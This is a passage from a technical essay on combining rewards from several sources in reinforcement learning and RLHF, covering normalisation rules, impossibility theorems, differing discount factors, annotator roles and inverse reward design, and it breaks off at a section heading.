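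With three responses, the ratio between gaps in a source's rewards doesn't depend on the scale. If the gap between x and y is a fifth of the gap between y and z, it remains a fifth in any units. But a rule that used this ratio to decide between x and y would let z affect the choice, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The normalisation rules below violate it in this way.

Blackorby and Bossert think the most promising solution is to allow comparisons between people. With three or more sources that all share a unit and a zero, the plain sum is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment, continuity, independence of unconcerned sources and a strong form of unanimity. Replacing continuity with a weak fairness requirement also allows leximin, which favours the worst-off source and moves up to the next worst-off when there is a tie.

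#### Agents made of modules

The same problem arises in modular reinforcement learning, where an agent's modules each learn to pursue their own reward and an arbitrator turns their preferences into one action. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, treated the modules as voters and proved an impossibility result. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) lists the five properties that an arbitrator can't combine when there are at least three actions: it works with any set of modules, follows them when they are unanimous, ignores irrelevant alternatives, ignores the scale of each module's values, and doesn't let one module always win.

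Invariance to scale matters most to a programmer who wants to reuse somebody else's module. Simpkins and Isbell tested it with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. One module receives a reward of 1 for eating and -0.1 for every step without food. The other receives -1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the second module's rewards by 10, as if a different programmer had written it. An agent that added up the modules' values settled at a lower score than before.

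Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, gives the arbitrator a separate reward: 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for an ordinary step. The arbitrator learns which module to follow in each situation without using the size of the modules' values, so multiplying one module's values by 10 did no harm. However, they also scored the agents with these same rewards, which favours the method trained on them.

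The arbitrator's reward now sets the common scale, and someone had to decide in designing it how a meal compares with an encounter with the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that this relaxes the ban on dictators, since the arbitrator is one. Following one module at a time also rules out actions that no module ranks first but that are acceptable under all of them.

### Taking the scale from the options

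The remaining ways around the problem derive a scale from the available responses. Range normalisation, which economists call relative utilitarianism, rescales each source's rewards so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adds them with weights. Variance normalisation divides each source's rewards by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The Nash product raises each source's gain over some baseline to the power of that source's weight, then multiplies the results. Doubling a source's rewards and its baseline doubles its gains, which multiplies every policy's product by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

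All three ignore the units of the original rewards. To see what they cost, take two sources with opposite views of x and y:

| | Source 1 (weight 0.45) | Source 2 (weight 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z, added later | 0.5 | −9 |

With only x and y available, range normalisation changes nothing. Response x scores 0.45 and y scores 0.55, so y wins.

A response z is then added, and only the second source scores it very low, at −9. That source's rewards now range from −9 to 1, so x rises from 0 to 0.9 on its normalised scale while y stays at 1. The total for x becomes 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.945, while y still has 0.55, so x now wins. This happens because the second source's low reward for z shrinks the normalised gap between x and y. A reward of −0.23 for z from the second source would have been low enough to reverse the ranking.

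| Rule | x and y only | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, original units | y leads by 0.10 | y leads by 0.10 |
| Range normalisation | y leads by 0.10 | x leads by 0.40 |
| Variance normalisation | y leads by 0.20 | x leads by 0.98 |
| Nash product, baseline at each source's worst response | 45% x, 55% y | 100% x |
| Nash product, both baselines fixed at −1 | 35% x, 65% y | 35% x, 65% y |

The Nash product usually recommends a mixture, which is why its rows show probabilities. With a fixed baseline, adding z doesn't change its result. It also satisfies independence of unconcerned sources, since the logarithm of the product is a sum of the form that Debreu described. But each source's influence now depends on its reward for the baseline, as it did on its range before. If the second source's reward for the baseline had been −9 instead of −1, the rule would have chosen x every time, with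 or without z. In practice the baseline might be a refusal or the average response of the reference policy, and a source that gives it an especially low reward loses influence.

Skalse and Abate's theorem also applies to the Nash product. No single reward can express it, because it can rank a mixture above both of its components. Zhong and colleagues' method belongs to the same family, as it maximises a geometric mean of what the parties receive.

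#### Freezing the scale

A developer can keep new responses from changing the scale by computing each source's range or standard deviation once, on a fixed set of reference responses, and reusing that value. The normalised rewards then combine as an ordinary weighted sum, so adding or removing a source doesn't change the trade-off rates between the others. Those rates still depend on the choice of reference set.

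For a large set, normalising by standard deviation is safer than normalising by range. Suppose the set contains 500 responses like x, 500 like y and a single z. The second source's range is still ten times what it would be without z, so x still scores higher than y under range normalisation. The second source's standard deviation is only 17 per cent higher than it would be without z, so y stays slightly ahead of x under standard deviation normalisation.

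Variance normalisation, however, makes a source's penalties larger when they are rare in the reference set. Suppose a safety source gives 1 to harmless responses and 0 to dangerous ones. If one response in a thousand is dangerous, the normalised gap between the two kinds is 31.6. If one in ten is dangerous, the gap is 3.3. A team that moved from the first proportion to the second by adding dangerous examples, presumably to make the model safer, would cut the weight of every safety penalty by about nine-tenths.

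Both kinds of normalisation also give full weight to sources with almost no preferences. If a source is indifferent and its fitted reward varies only because of random errors, normalisation stretches those errors to the same scale as the other sources' real preferences.

### Voting between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two such rules in simulations. The objectives come from moral theories, each with its own reward and a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it. Multiplying the rewards by the credences and adding them up would favour whichever theory had numerically larger rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore wanted each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence alone.

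In the first rule, Nash voting, every theory gets an equal budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the agent scales each theory's votes by its credence in that theory. The theories are modeled as competing players that learn how to vote. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this game, not the Nash product. The second rule, variance voting, leaves no room for tactical voting. It divides each theory's estimate of future reward by the estimate's typical spread across the situations the agent meets, then takes the credence-weighted sum.

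The test cases were grid versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards somebody else. A utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused.

In the basic case, the agent could divert the trolley from a group of people to one bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, because each theory spent its whole budget every time. When two such decisions shared one budget, the theories saved some votes for the higher-stakes choice. Variance voting accounted for the number of people even in a single decision.

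Another case included a compromise, which was to divert the trolley towards two people. This scored −1 for the deontologist and −2 for the utilitarian. Pushing a large man onto the track harmed one person but was the deontologist's worst option, at −4. Doing nothing was the deontologist's best option and usually the utilitarian's worst. Nash voting practically never chose the compromise, while variance voting often did when the credences in the two theories were close.

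The "doomsday" case had the opposite result. Ecoffet and Lehman added to the basic problem an action that harms a huge number of people, with a utility of −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. It is never the best action under either theory, but in many situations its availability changed the decision under variance voting from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, while decisions under Nash voting stayed the same.

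This happens for the same reason as with z above. In a simplified version with five people on the track, and with the spread computed from this one decision, the agent without the doomsday action diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. Adding the doomsday action raises the utilitarian's standard deviation from 2 to 140 and the deontologist's from 0.5 to 4.5, which raises the required credence to 89 per cent. Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend that fix to harder ones.

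Variance voting has another problem when a developer changes the weights. The spread depends on which situations the agent meets, which depend on its policy, which in turn depends on the credences. Raising one theory's credence can therefore change the scale of all the others. Ecoffet and Lehman handle this by training under many credences and fitting a model that predicts the spread for each, so the developer can reweight the theories without retraining. They also construct an environment in which the spread never settles.

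These are toy problems with two theories and a few actions, and Nash voting was often unstable even on them. They show that the failures can occur, but not how often they would occur in a language model.

Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest asking people for the scale directly, either by having them give numbers or by having them choose in cases where the theories conflict. For learned rewards, this could mean showing judges pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is shorter. If the judges are evenly split when one response is ahead by one unit of helpfulness and the other by two units of brevity, helpfulness should get twice the weight. This weighting holds only for the rewards as currently fitted. If the developer later hires more careful brevity annotators, the brevity unit changes and the judges have to be asked again.

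## Objectives that discount the future at different rates

The weighted sums in the last section combined rewards that all arrived at once. When an agent collects rewards over many steps, its objectives may discount later rewards at different rates. A weighted sum can then make the agent abandon its earlier plans, even if every reward is in the same unit and the weights never change.

### Work and play

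A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. A reward r that arrives after t steps counts as γᵗ × r. A reward ten steps away keeps 35 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.1 per cent at 0.5.

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it prefers for tomorrow is still the one it prefers when tomorrow comes. An agent with a single discount factor is always consistent in this sense, because the discounted values of all remaining rewards grow by the same factor with each step, so its ranking of plans stays the same.

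Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how two discount factors can break this. Each day an agent either works, for a reward of 0.3, or plays, for a reward of 0.5. The work objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and the play objective 0.5, and both have a weight of one. Working for ever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00, and the other values follow in the same way:

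| Plan | Work | Play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play on day one, then work | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Play on days one and two, then work | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Seen from day one, a day of work on day two is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and a day of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so work is slightly better. But on the morning of day two, work that day is worth 0.30 and play is worth 0.50. If the agent plans again every morning, it postpones work each time, so it never works and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

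### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis's theorem says that this isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. It rests on four conditions:

- Each objective has a Markov reward (one that doesn't depend on the past), and so does the combination.
- Each objective ranks uncertain plans by their average value, and so does the combination.
- The combination is dynamically consistent.
- The combination satisfies unanimity and Pareto indifference.

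No combination can meet all four when the objectives' discount factors are free to differ.

The example can show the core of the proof. Harsanyi's theorem implies that a plan's combined value is a weighted sum of its work and play values. If two plans that start tomorrow have equal play values, and their work values tomorrow differ by d, then their combined values tomorrow will differ by work's weight times d. Today the combined difference is 0.9 times that, because the work objective discounts by one day.

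Dynamic consistency requires today's ranking of such plans, and of gambles between them, to match tomorrow's. Two rankings of gambles match only if every difference in value under one is the same multiple of the corresponding difference under the other. That multiple is the combination's discount factor, so here it has to be 0.9. By the same argument, plans that differ only for the play objective require a discount factor of 0.5, and the combination cannot meet both requirements because it has only one discount factor.

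Letting the combined discount factor vary from step to step doesn't help. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) consider preferences over histories that satisfy the usual expected-utility axioms. They prove that these preferences come from a Markov reward exactly when putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step. In the example, the same step multiplies a gap in work by 0.9 and a gap in play by 0.5, so it fails the condition.

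### Letting the weights decay

The argument assumed that work and play have the same weights tomorrow as today. If the weights can change, the contradiction disappears. For every gap to shrink by a common factor, tomorrow's weights must be proportional to today's weights multiplied by each objective's own discount factor. After t steps, then,

weight of objective i = starting weight × γᵢᵗ

On day one the agent compares 0.30 for work with 0.50 for play, so it plays. On day two the values are 0.27 and 0.25, so it works. On day three they are 0.24 and 0.13, and work's relative advantage keeps growing. However often the agent replans, it still carries out the plan worth 3.20.

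The drawback is that the reward now depends on history, since a day of play counts for less the longer the agent has been running. Bowling and colleagues point out that any preferences satisfying the expected-utility axioms have a history-dependent reward, defined as the change in utility at each step, but computing it may require remembering the whole history. Here the agent needs to store only one number per objective, its current weight. Once the agent's state includes these weights, the reward is Markov again and ordinary training methods apply.

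If the discount factors are constant, the agent could track elapsed time instead of the stored numbers. But Bowling and colleagues describe earlier work in which Pitis argued for discount factors that vary with the situation and action. The stored numbers then depend on what the agent did as well as how long it has been running.

The theorem doesn't determine the combined discount factor, Γ. If the agent discounts its combined reward by Γ and multiplies each stored weight by γᵢ / Γ at every step, the powers of Γ cancel, so any positive Γ gives the same ranking of plans. With Γ at 0.9, work's weight stays at 1 and play's falls by 44 per cent a day. With Γ at 0.5, play's weight stays at 1 and work's grows by 80 per cent a day. The first choice is more convenient to compute with because no weight grows without limit.

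### Changing the objectives midway

When weights decay, the weight of play depends on the date. By day six the weights of work and play have fallen from 1 and 1 to 0.59 and 0.03, a ratio of about 19 to 1. This ratio depends only on the two starting weights, the two discount factors and the time elapsed. A developer can therefore delete a third objective on day six without changing the ratio, as long as the stored numbers stay as they are.

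If the developer resets the weights to 1 and 1 when deleting it, the agent takes another day off. If the developer often changed the objectives and reset the weights each time, the agent would again procrastinate endlessly.

An objective that the developer switches off temporarily still needs its weight updated. If play goes off on day two, when its weight is 0.5, and comes back on day six with the same weight, a day of play counts for 0.25 compared with 0.18 for work, so the agent plays. With the correct weight of 0.03, a day of play would have counted for less than 0.02.

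An entirely new objective is harder to weight, because consistency with earlier plans doesn't determine its weight. Suppose an exercise objective with a discount factor of 0.8 is added on day six. The developer could backdate it, giving it the weight it would have by then if it had started on day one with a weight of 1. That weight is 0.33, a little over half of work's. The developer could instead add it with a weight of 1, which is 1.7 times work's. Both choices are defensible. The developer should also state the new weight as a ratio to an existing one, because the stored weights depend on Γ. With Γ at 0.9, work's weight on day six is still 1, so a new objective with a weight of 1 would only equal it.

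### The dispute among economists

Economists had already encountered both the problem and the solution in households and societies whose members differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that any method of combining such people's preferences is time inconsistent if it respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one person. They also ran laboratory experiments in which subjects chose payments for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects favoured early payments more strongly when the earliest payment was immediate, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

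Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, dispute the conclusion. They separate three properties:

- Time consistency means that a plan which is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance means that the group ranks future plans in the same way on every date.
- Stationarity means that, on a given date, putting the same first step in front of two plans doesn't change their order.

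Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. A weighted sum over people with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it can't be both consistent and invariant. Jackson and Yariv find consistency impossible because their definition of it includes invariance. Millner and Heal show that, without invariance, a weighted sum is consistent if and only if each person's weight decays by that person's own discount factor. This is Pitis's rule with the weights rescaled to sum to one. Hayashi derives the same formula in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2011). Pitis's theorem still holds despite this criticism, because its Markov condition explicitly assumes the invariance that Millner and Heal would give up.

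Their point does weaken the experiments. The subjects made one-off choices between streams of payments, and nobody asked them after the first payment whether they wanted to change their choice. The results show that the subjects' choices were not stationary, but provide little evidence about whether they would have stuck to a plan. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues as better evidence. It strongly rejected the hypothesis that households act on one shared discount factor and constant weights, but found considerable support for weights that change over time. The model with changing weights is more flexible, so some of its better fit was to be expected.

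### Forcing everyone onto one discount factor

Recent work on reinforcement learning with several objectives can avoid the theorem by defining the problem with a single discount factor for all objectives. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) and *From Intents to Actions* (2026) both do this, which makes fixed weights consistent. Sharing a factor is harmless if the developer would have chosen different factors only to make training easier, but it changes which policy is optimal if the factors express what the sources want. In the work-and-play example, any shared factor makes the agent play every day, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3 on each day separately.

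A shared discount factor can even violate unanimity. Suppose plan A gives the work objective 1 tomorrow and the play objective 0.6 today, while plan B gives work 0.8 today and play 1 tomorrow. Both objectives prefer A under their own discount factors, work by 0.9 to 0.8 and play by 0.6 to 0.5. With a shared factor of 0.7, however, B scores higher in total, by 1.5 to 1.3. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, therefore adopt a different condition, consensus Pareto, and show that society can then select a single rate by a generalised form of median voting.

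Another approach is to accept that preferences will shift and look for a plan that later decision-makers have no reason to abandon. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) does this for decisions about when to stop. This would help little in the work-and-play example, because if later choices don't depend on earlier ones, the only such plan is to play every day.

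### Should the first day decide?

As the weights decay, the more patient objective gains a larger share of the total. By day eleven, play has 0.3 per cent of the total weight. *Discounting under disagreement* proves a related result, that a single agent standing in for a group must in the long run become as patient as the group's most patient member. The shift away from play follows from weights that somebody chose on day one. Someone who takes charge on day eleven and also values work and play equally could reasonably ask why that earlier choice should bind them.

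Millner and Heal's answer depends on who is affected. They imagine twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally, and after ten years the impatient twin has spent much more of her share than the patient one. A planner with time-invariant preferences would now divide what remains equally again, taking savings from the patient twin to fund the other's sports cars. Most people, they think, would find this unfair, because the impatient twin has already had her enjoyment. Decaying weights on the future are in fact equivalent to constant weights on each person's total since the start, past included. (Under the weighted sum, the new weights depend only on the time elapsed. Hayashi shows that a rule which also cares about equality has to lower the weights of those who did well in the past.)

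Their second case is a country deciding each year how much of its oil to extract. The decision-makers change with each generation, and earlier ones have no say in later decisions. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of how such a country would behave, but don't claim that the country ought to behave that way.

Pitis responds with historical discounting, which gives up some dynamic consistency for fairness between generations. In a simple version for work and play, each day's decision-maker is a new generation that starts with equal weights on the two. Today's weights are the sum of the weights that the current generation and every earlier one would want today, with those of a generation from n days ago multiplied by ηⁿ. If η is zero, only the current generation counts, so the agent plans afresh each day.

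| Rule | Days of play before work starts | Value seen from day one |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying weights | 1 | 3.20 |
| η = 1 | 3 | 3.06 |
| η = 0.8 | 4 | 2.91 |
| η = 0.7 | 6 | 2.58 |
| η of two-thirds or less | Never starts | 1.00 |

With η at 1, the first generation loses 0.14 compared with decaying weights, and work starts on day four instead of on day two as that generation had planned. The second and third generations gain. They get 3.18 and 3.20, valued from their own point in time, instead of the 3.00 they would get under decaying weights, which would have them work every day. Later generations work every day under both rules.

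## Should a source's influence be independent of the others?

So far, it has counted as a fault when a safety source changes the balance between helpfulness and brevity. But some dependence between sources may be right. The argument for independence runs as follows:

1. A source's weight comes from its own standing, not from what it adds to the other sources.
2. A source can compare two responses to a prompt without knowing how the model responds to other prompts.
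3. A gain on one objective is worth the same however well the response does on the others.
4. Therefore, a source should contribute the same amount to the comparison of two responses whichever other sources are present.

Each of the three premises is true of some sources and false of others.

### Evidence or entitlement

Weighting each source only by its own standing suits voters but not witnesses. Two citizens who hold the same opinion for the same reason still get a full vote each, but how much a witness adds depends on how their judgment relates to the others'. Suppose the odds that response z is toxic are even, and an annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time says that it is. The odds are now 4 to 1. A second annotator, equally reliable, then agrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, so the second adds 1.39 to the log-odds. If the second copied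 the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
- Evidence: annotators provide information, either about a fact or about what a community believes.
- Authority: annotators have a right to a say because they represent the public, whether or not their answers are correct.

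How to treat a source that disagrees with the rest depends on which of these roles annotators have. If they are an extension of the designers, the designers can overrule or remove anyone who disagrees with them. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and because they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. If annotators are evidence about a fact, a dissenter may be mistaken or may know something the others don't. If they are meant to represent the public, removing dissenters undermines the annotators' authority.

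A copied judgment adds no evidence about whether z is toxic. If the developer wants to know what a community believes, however, repetition is useful because it shows how common an opinion is.

A source's authority is the strongest reason to keep its influence independent of the others, but it supports independence only partly. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority. A group can acquire it by being a random or representative sample, probably with the designers' consent. Each member's claim to authority therefore depends on who else is in the group. If a developer removes every annotator over 60, the others can no longer claim to speak for the whole public, although their own judgments haven't changed. If only some of the older annotators leave, the developer might give more weight to the older annotators who remain, which also makes one source's influence depend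 on the others.

Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with annotators in the role that suits it. Annotators might provide evidence about factual accuracy, have authority over political controversies, and extend the designers' taste in tone. A defender of independence could accept this and require independence only between pipelines. The developer could then discount two fact-checkers who copy each other without changing the weight of tone. But somebody still has to set the weights between pipelines, and Coyne points out that this again raises the question of whether to rely on the designers' preferences, evidence or people with authority.

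### Treating a reward as evidence

The standard way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward, the developer works out how likely each source's judgments would be if that candidate were the true reward. The developer then multiplies these likelihoods together, and by the candidate's prior probability, to find how plausible the candidate is.

This method can keep the sources' influences independent, because multiplying likelihoods is the same as adding their logarithms. If the sources' errors are independent given the true reward, each source contributes its own term, which the developer can add or delete without changing the others. The influences are no longer independent if the errors are correlated or if the developer is wrong about how a source makes errors.

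Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this reasoning to rewards that people write by hand. A designer usually tries out a reward in some training environment and adjusts it until the behaviour looks right. The finished reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in that environment and weak evidence about anything else. Their model is

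P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × average true reward of the resulting training behaviour)

where k measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Candidates that make the same judgments about behaviour in the training environment remain equally plausible, even if they disagree about situations that never came up there.

They tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt to grass. The designer's training map had no lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The written reward had no penalty for lava, so a robot that followed it literally could drive through it. Inverse reward design left the weight on lava uncertain, and a robot that planned for the worst plausible weight reliably avoided lava in the simple versions of the task. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the familiar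 terrains. The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, which is a drawback.

The lava problem complicates independence of unconcerned sources, because equal scores can mean either that a source is indifferent or that nobody considered the case. A safety team that never looked at code might give secure and insecure programs the same score. If the developer treats this tie as indifference, the other sources determine the ranking, but if the developer treats it as missing information, the right response may be to ask the safety team.

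#### A separate reward for each environment

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let a designer write a separate reward for each training environment. They then combine these rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. In their user studies, people tuned rewards for a grid world and for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. Designing the rewards separately took 51 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all the environments together. It also reduced the shortfall from the best achievable reward in new environments by 70 per cent.

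The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. For example, the likelihood from an environment without fragile objects is the same for every weight on fragility, so only the other environments provide evidence about that weight.

But these results depend on there being one true reward. In the grid-world study, the experimenters chose it, showed participants the behaviour it produced and asked them to write rewards that reproduced that behaviour. The method also assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. If the designer misunderstands how the robot measures distance, the same mistake could appear in all the rewards, and multiplying the likelihoods would count each repetition as independent evidence.

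### When confident sources conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, but learning from her behaviour gives high confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of these conclusions is wrong.

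Multiplying likelihoods can hide disagreement between sources. Suppose two sources estimate the same weight, one at 0 and the other at 10, each with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. With no prior preference between values, the combined estimate is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A weight of 5 is almost impossible given either source alone, yet the standard deviation is the same as if both sources had estimated 5.

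Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a conflict should instead leave the agent with a broad distribution over possible rewards. They want this distribution to have four properties:

- **Mixed weights.** Each source may be wrong about some features and right about others, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one source puts nine times as much weight on a flight's duration as on its price, and the other does the reverse, the distribution should also include the ratios in between.
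- **Informativeness.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should too. The strongest version applies this separately to each feature of the behaviour.
- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources favour should appear about equally often.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), draws each reward in three steps:

1. Choose a random share b between 0 and 1.
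2. Simulate a batch of behaviour in which an agent pursues the first source's reward in a share b of the runs and the second source's reward in the rest.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole batch, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

Repeating these steps gives the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that each reward drawn from it leads to behaviour whose average features are a mixture of the two sources' averages. This behaviour therefore keeps any feature on which the sources' behaviour agrees, and its true value is never lower than that of the worse source. MIRD satisfies balance and the strongest form of informativeness but not the other two properties. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents that pursue the mixed-weight rewards, and it satisfies every property except the stronger forms of informativeness.

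Adding two sources' rewards can favour a response that lacks a feature found in both sources' top choices. Suppose one source scores three responses 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. Only the first two include a safety warning. Each source alone would choose a response with the warning, but the sum favours the third. This is a good compromise if the sources are claimants, since each gets nine-tenths of its maximum score. But if they are evidence, the warning in both top choices may indicate something that neither reward captures.

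#### Caution against informativeness

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent could make flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, and it couldn't undo any of these steps. It tried to avoid actions that would make rewards in the distribution harder to satisfy later.

In one test, the first source scored cake 3 and toast 0, the second did the reverse, and both scored pasta 1. With MIRD the agent made dough, because both sources' behaviour led to food made from dough. With MIRD-IF it kept the flour, because both scores of 3 might be mistakes, in which case pasta would be best. A distribution that guards against more errors gives the agent less reason to act. Making dough is right if the sources' shared behaviour is informative, but if each of their weights could be wrong, the agent should keep the flour.

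In another test, one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the two rewards always led to toast. The larger reward dominated less often under MIRD and MIRD-IF than under the other methods, because they start from the behaviour that each reward produces and rely less on its size. However, they sometimes left the agent doing nothing when it should have made dough. These tests used a tiny environment and five random seeds. Each draw also requires its own run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation for a realistic system.

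If the pattern of errors is known and stable, a developer can keep each source's influence independent by merging duplicate sources and correcting unreliable ones before adding up the results. This stops working if two reward models share mistakes about medicine but not about code, since no fixed pair of weights is right for both subjects. It also fails when one of two duplicates is removed, because the remaining one should then get the full weight they had shared.

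### Priorities about the whole policy

Some sources can't compare two responses without knowing how the model responds to other prompts. Suppose two users ask how to clear a drain, and their messages differ only in a name that suggests the user's ethnicity. Someone who cares about equal treatment wants both users to get the same kind of answer, so whether the second user should get the long answer x or the short answer y depends on what the first user got.

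*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* makes this precise. Let a rule F assign a response to every prompt, and let u(F) measure how well the rule satisfies a priority. For one prompt, replace F's response with x, then with y, and leave the rest of the rule alone. The difference is

Δ(F) = u(F with x) − u(F with y)

A priority is inseparable on this comparison if Δ(F) is positive for some rules and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if Δ(F) equals some positive number δ for half the rules and −δ for the other half. In the drain example, let u be 1 if the two users get the same response and 0 otherwise. Then Δ(F) is +1 when the first user gets x and −1 when the first user gets y, so equal treatment is perfectly inseparable.

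If an annotator sees only the second prompt and gives equal consideration to everything the model might do elsewhere, the arguments for x and y cancel out. The paper proves that perfectly inseparable priorities don't affect such comparisons, so a developer can't learn their weight from any amount of this data.

The resulting errors can be large. Suppose someone must divide two equally valuable goods between two people, one of whom is a relative, and puts 90 per cent of the weight on sharing equally and 10 per cent on favouring the relative. In comparisons about one good at a time, the concern for equality cancels out, leaving only the preference for the relative. A rule learned from these comparisons gives both goods to the relative. This allocation scores 0.10 under the person's own weights, while an even split would score 0.95.

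Priorities that only partly cancel out can mislead the developer in another way. Suppose the person has no family preference but wants the first recipient to get 55 per cent of the goods and the second 45 per cent. Giving a good to the first recipient improves the score by 0.60 if the second already has the other good, while giving it to the second improves the score by 0.40 if the first already has the other. On average the person favours the first recipient for each good, so a reward fitted to these answers gives that recipient both.

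These results assume that people weigh all the possible backgrounds in the same way. Real annotators may instead picture a typical background. Their answers would then carry some information about equality, but only relative to that background, which the developer doesn't know.

Defenders of independence can reply that the sources should judge whole policies. In the paper's model, a person's overall score for a policy is a weighted sum of its scores on each priority, so each priority contributes independently at that level. But realistic problems have too many policies for people to compare. With two possible responses to each of 20 prompts, there are already more than a million deterministic policies.

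The paper suggests asking people to describe their priorities directly and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. To learn the weight of equal treatment, the developer would still need questions that cover several prompts at once. Training would also have to measure equal treatment across groups of responses, because a reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect unequal treatment.

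### Objectives that matter only under conditions

The remaining premise is that a gain on one objective is worth the same however well the response does on the others. This seems wrong for helpfulness and safety. The toxic answer z had rewards of 1.10 for helpfulness and −2.20 for safety. Suppose a response v is as dangerous and as brief as z, but its clearer instructions raise its helpfulness to 3. Its rewards sum to 0.80, which is higher than the harmless response x's 0.69. Yet clear instructions for making a toxic gas are no better than vague ones, and are probably worse.

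An annotator who says that one response is more helpful than another may not want the model to produce either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises current methods for mistaking judgments under a specific norm for people's all-things-considered preferences.

If helpfulness has a limited range, giving safety a large enough weight ranks every dangerous response below every safe one. But among equally dangerous responses, the most helpful still scores highest. Transforming each reward before adding, so that the sum acts more like a logical "and", can shrink this advantage but can't reverse it if higher helpfulness still increases the total.

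Multiplying helpfulness by the probability that a response is safe preserves independence as long as both numbers are positive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so equally safe responses still rank in order of helpfulness. Independence fails only when the probability of safety is zero, because the product is then zero however helpful the response is. The product also requires a helpfulness scale with a meaningful zero, which a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't have.

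A better reply is that v is more dangerous than z because clearer instructions enable more harm. A safety source that measures expected harm would therefore give v a lower score, and an ordinary sum could then rank v below z. This restores independence if the safety source makes such fine distinctions, but not if safety annotators only mark whether a response breaks a rule, because v and z then get the same mark.

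The developer could also redefine helpfulness by telling annotators to give no credit for help with something dangerous. The developer can then add the new objective to brevity without giving v credit for its clarity. However, the helpfulness scores now contain judgments about safety. If the developer removes the safety source, some of its influence remains, and if the safety standard changes, annotators have to judge helpfulness again. Doing the same for every condition would eventually merge all the objectives into a single judgment of overall quality, which the developer could no longer separate into its parts.

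## Learning a separate reward for each objective

To be able to remove an objective later, a developer has to store it separately from the start. The main modular parameterisation gives each response a list of rewards, one per source or principle, and combines them with a function F that the developer chooses after learning:

R(x) = F(r₁(x), r₂(x), …, rₙ(x))

Once the individual rewards are fitted, the developer can change a weight, delete an objective or replace F without refitting any reward. The policy still needs retraining, and the weights still depend on the rewards' units. How completely an objective can be removed depends on how much of a network the rewards share.

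### Separate models and shared networks

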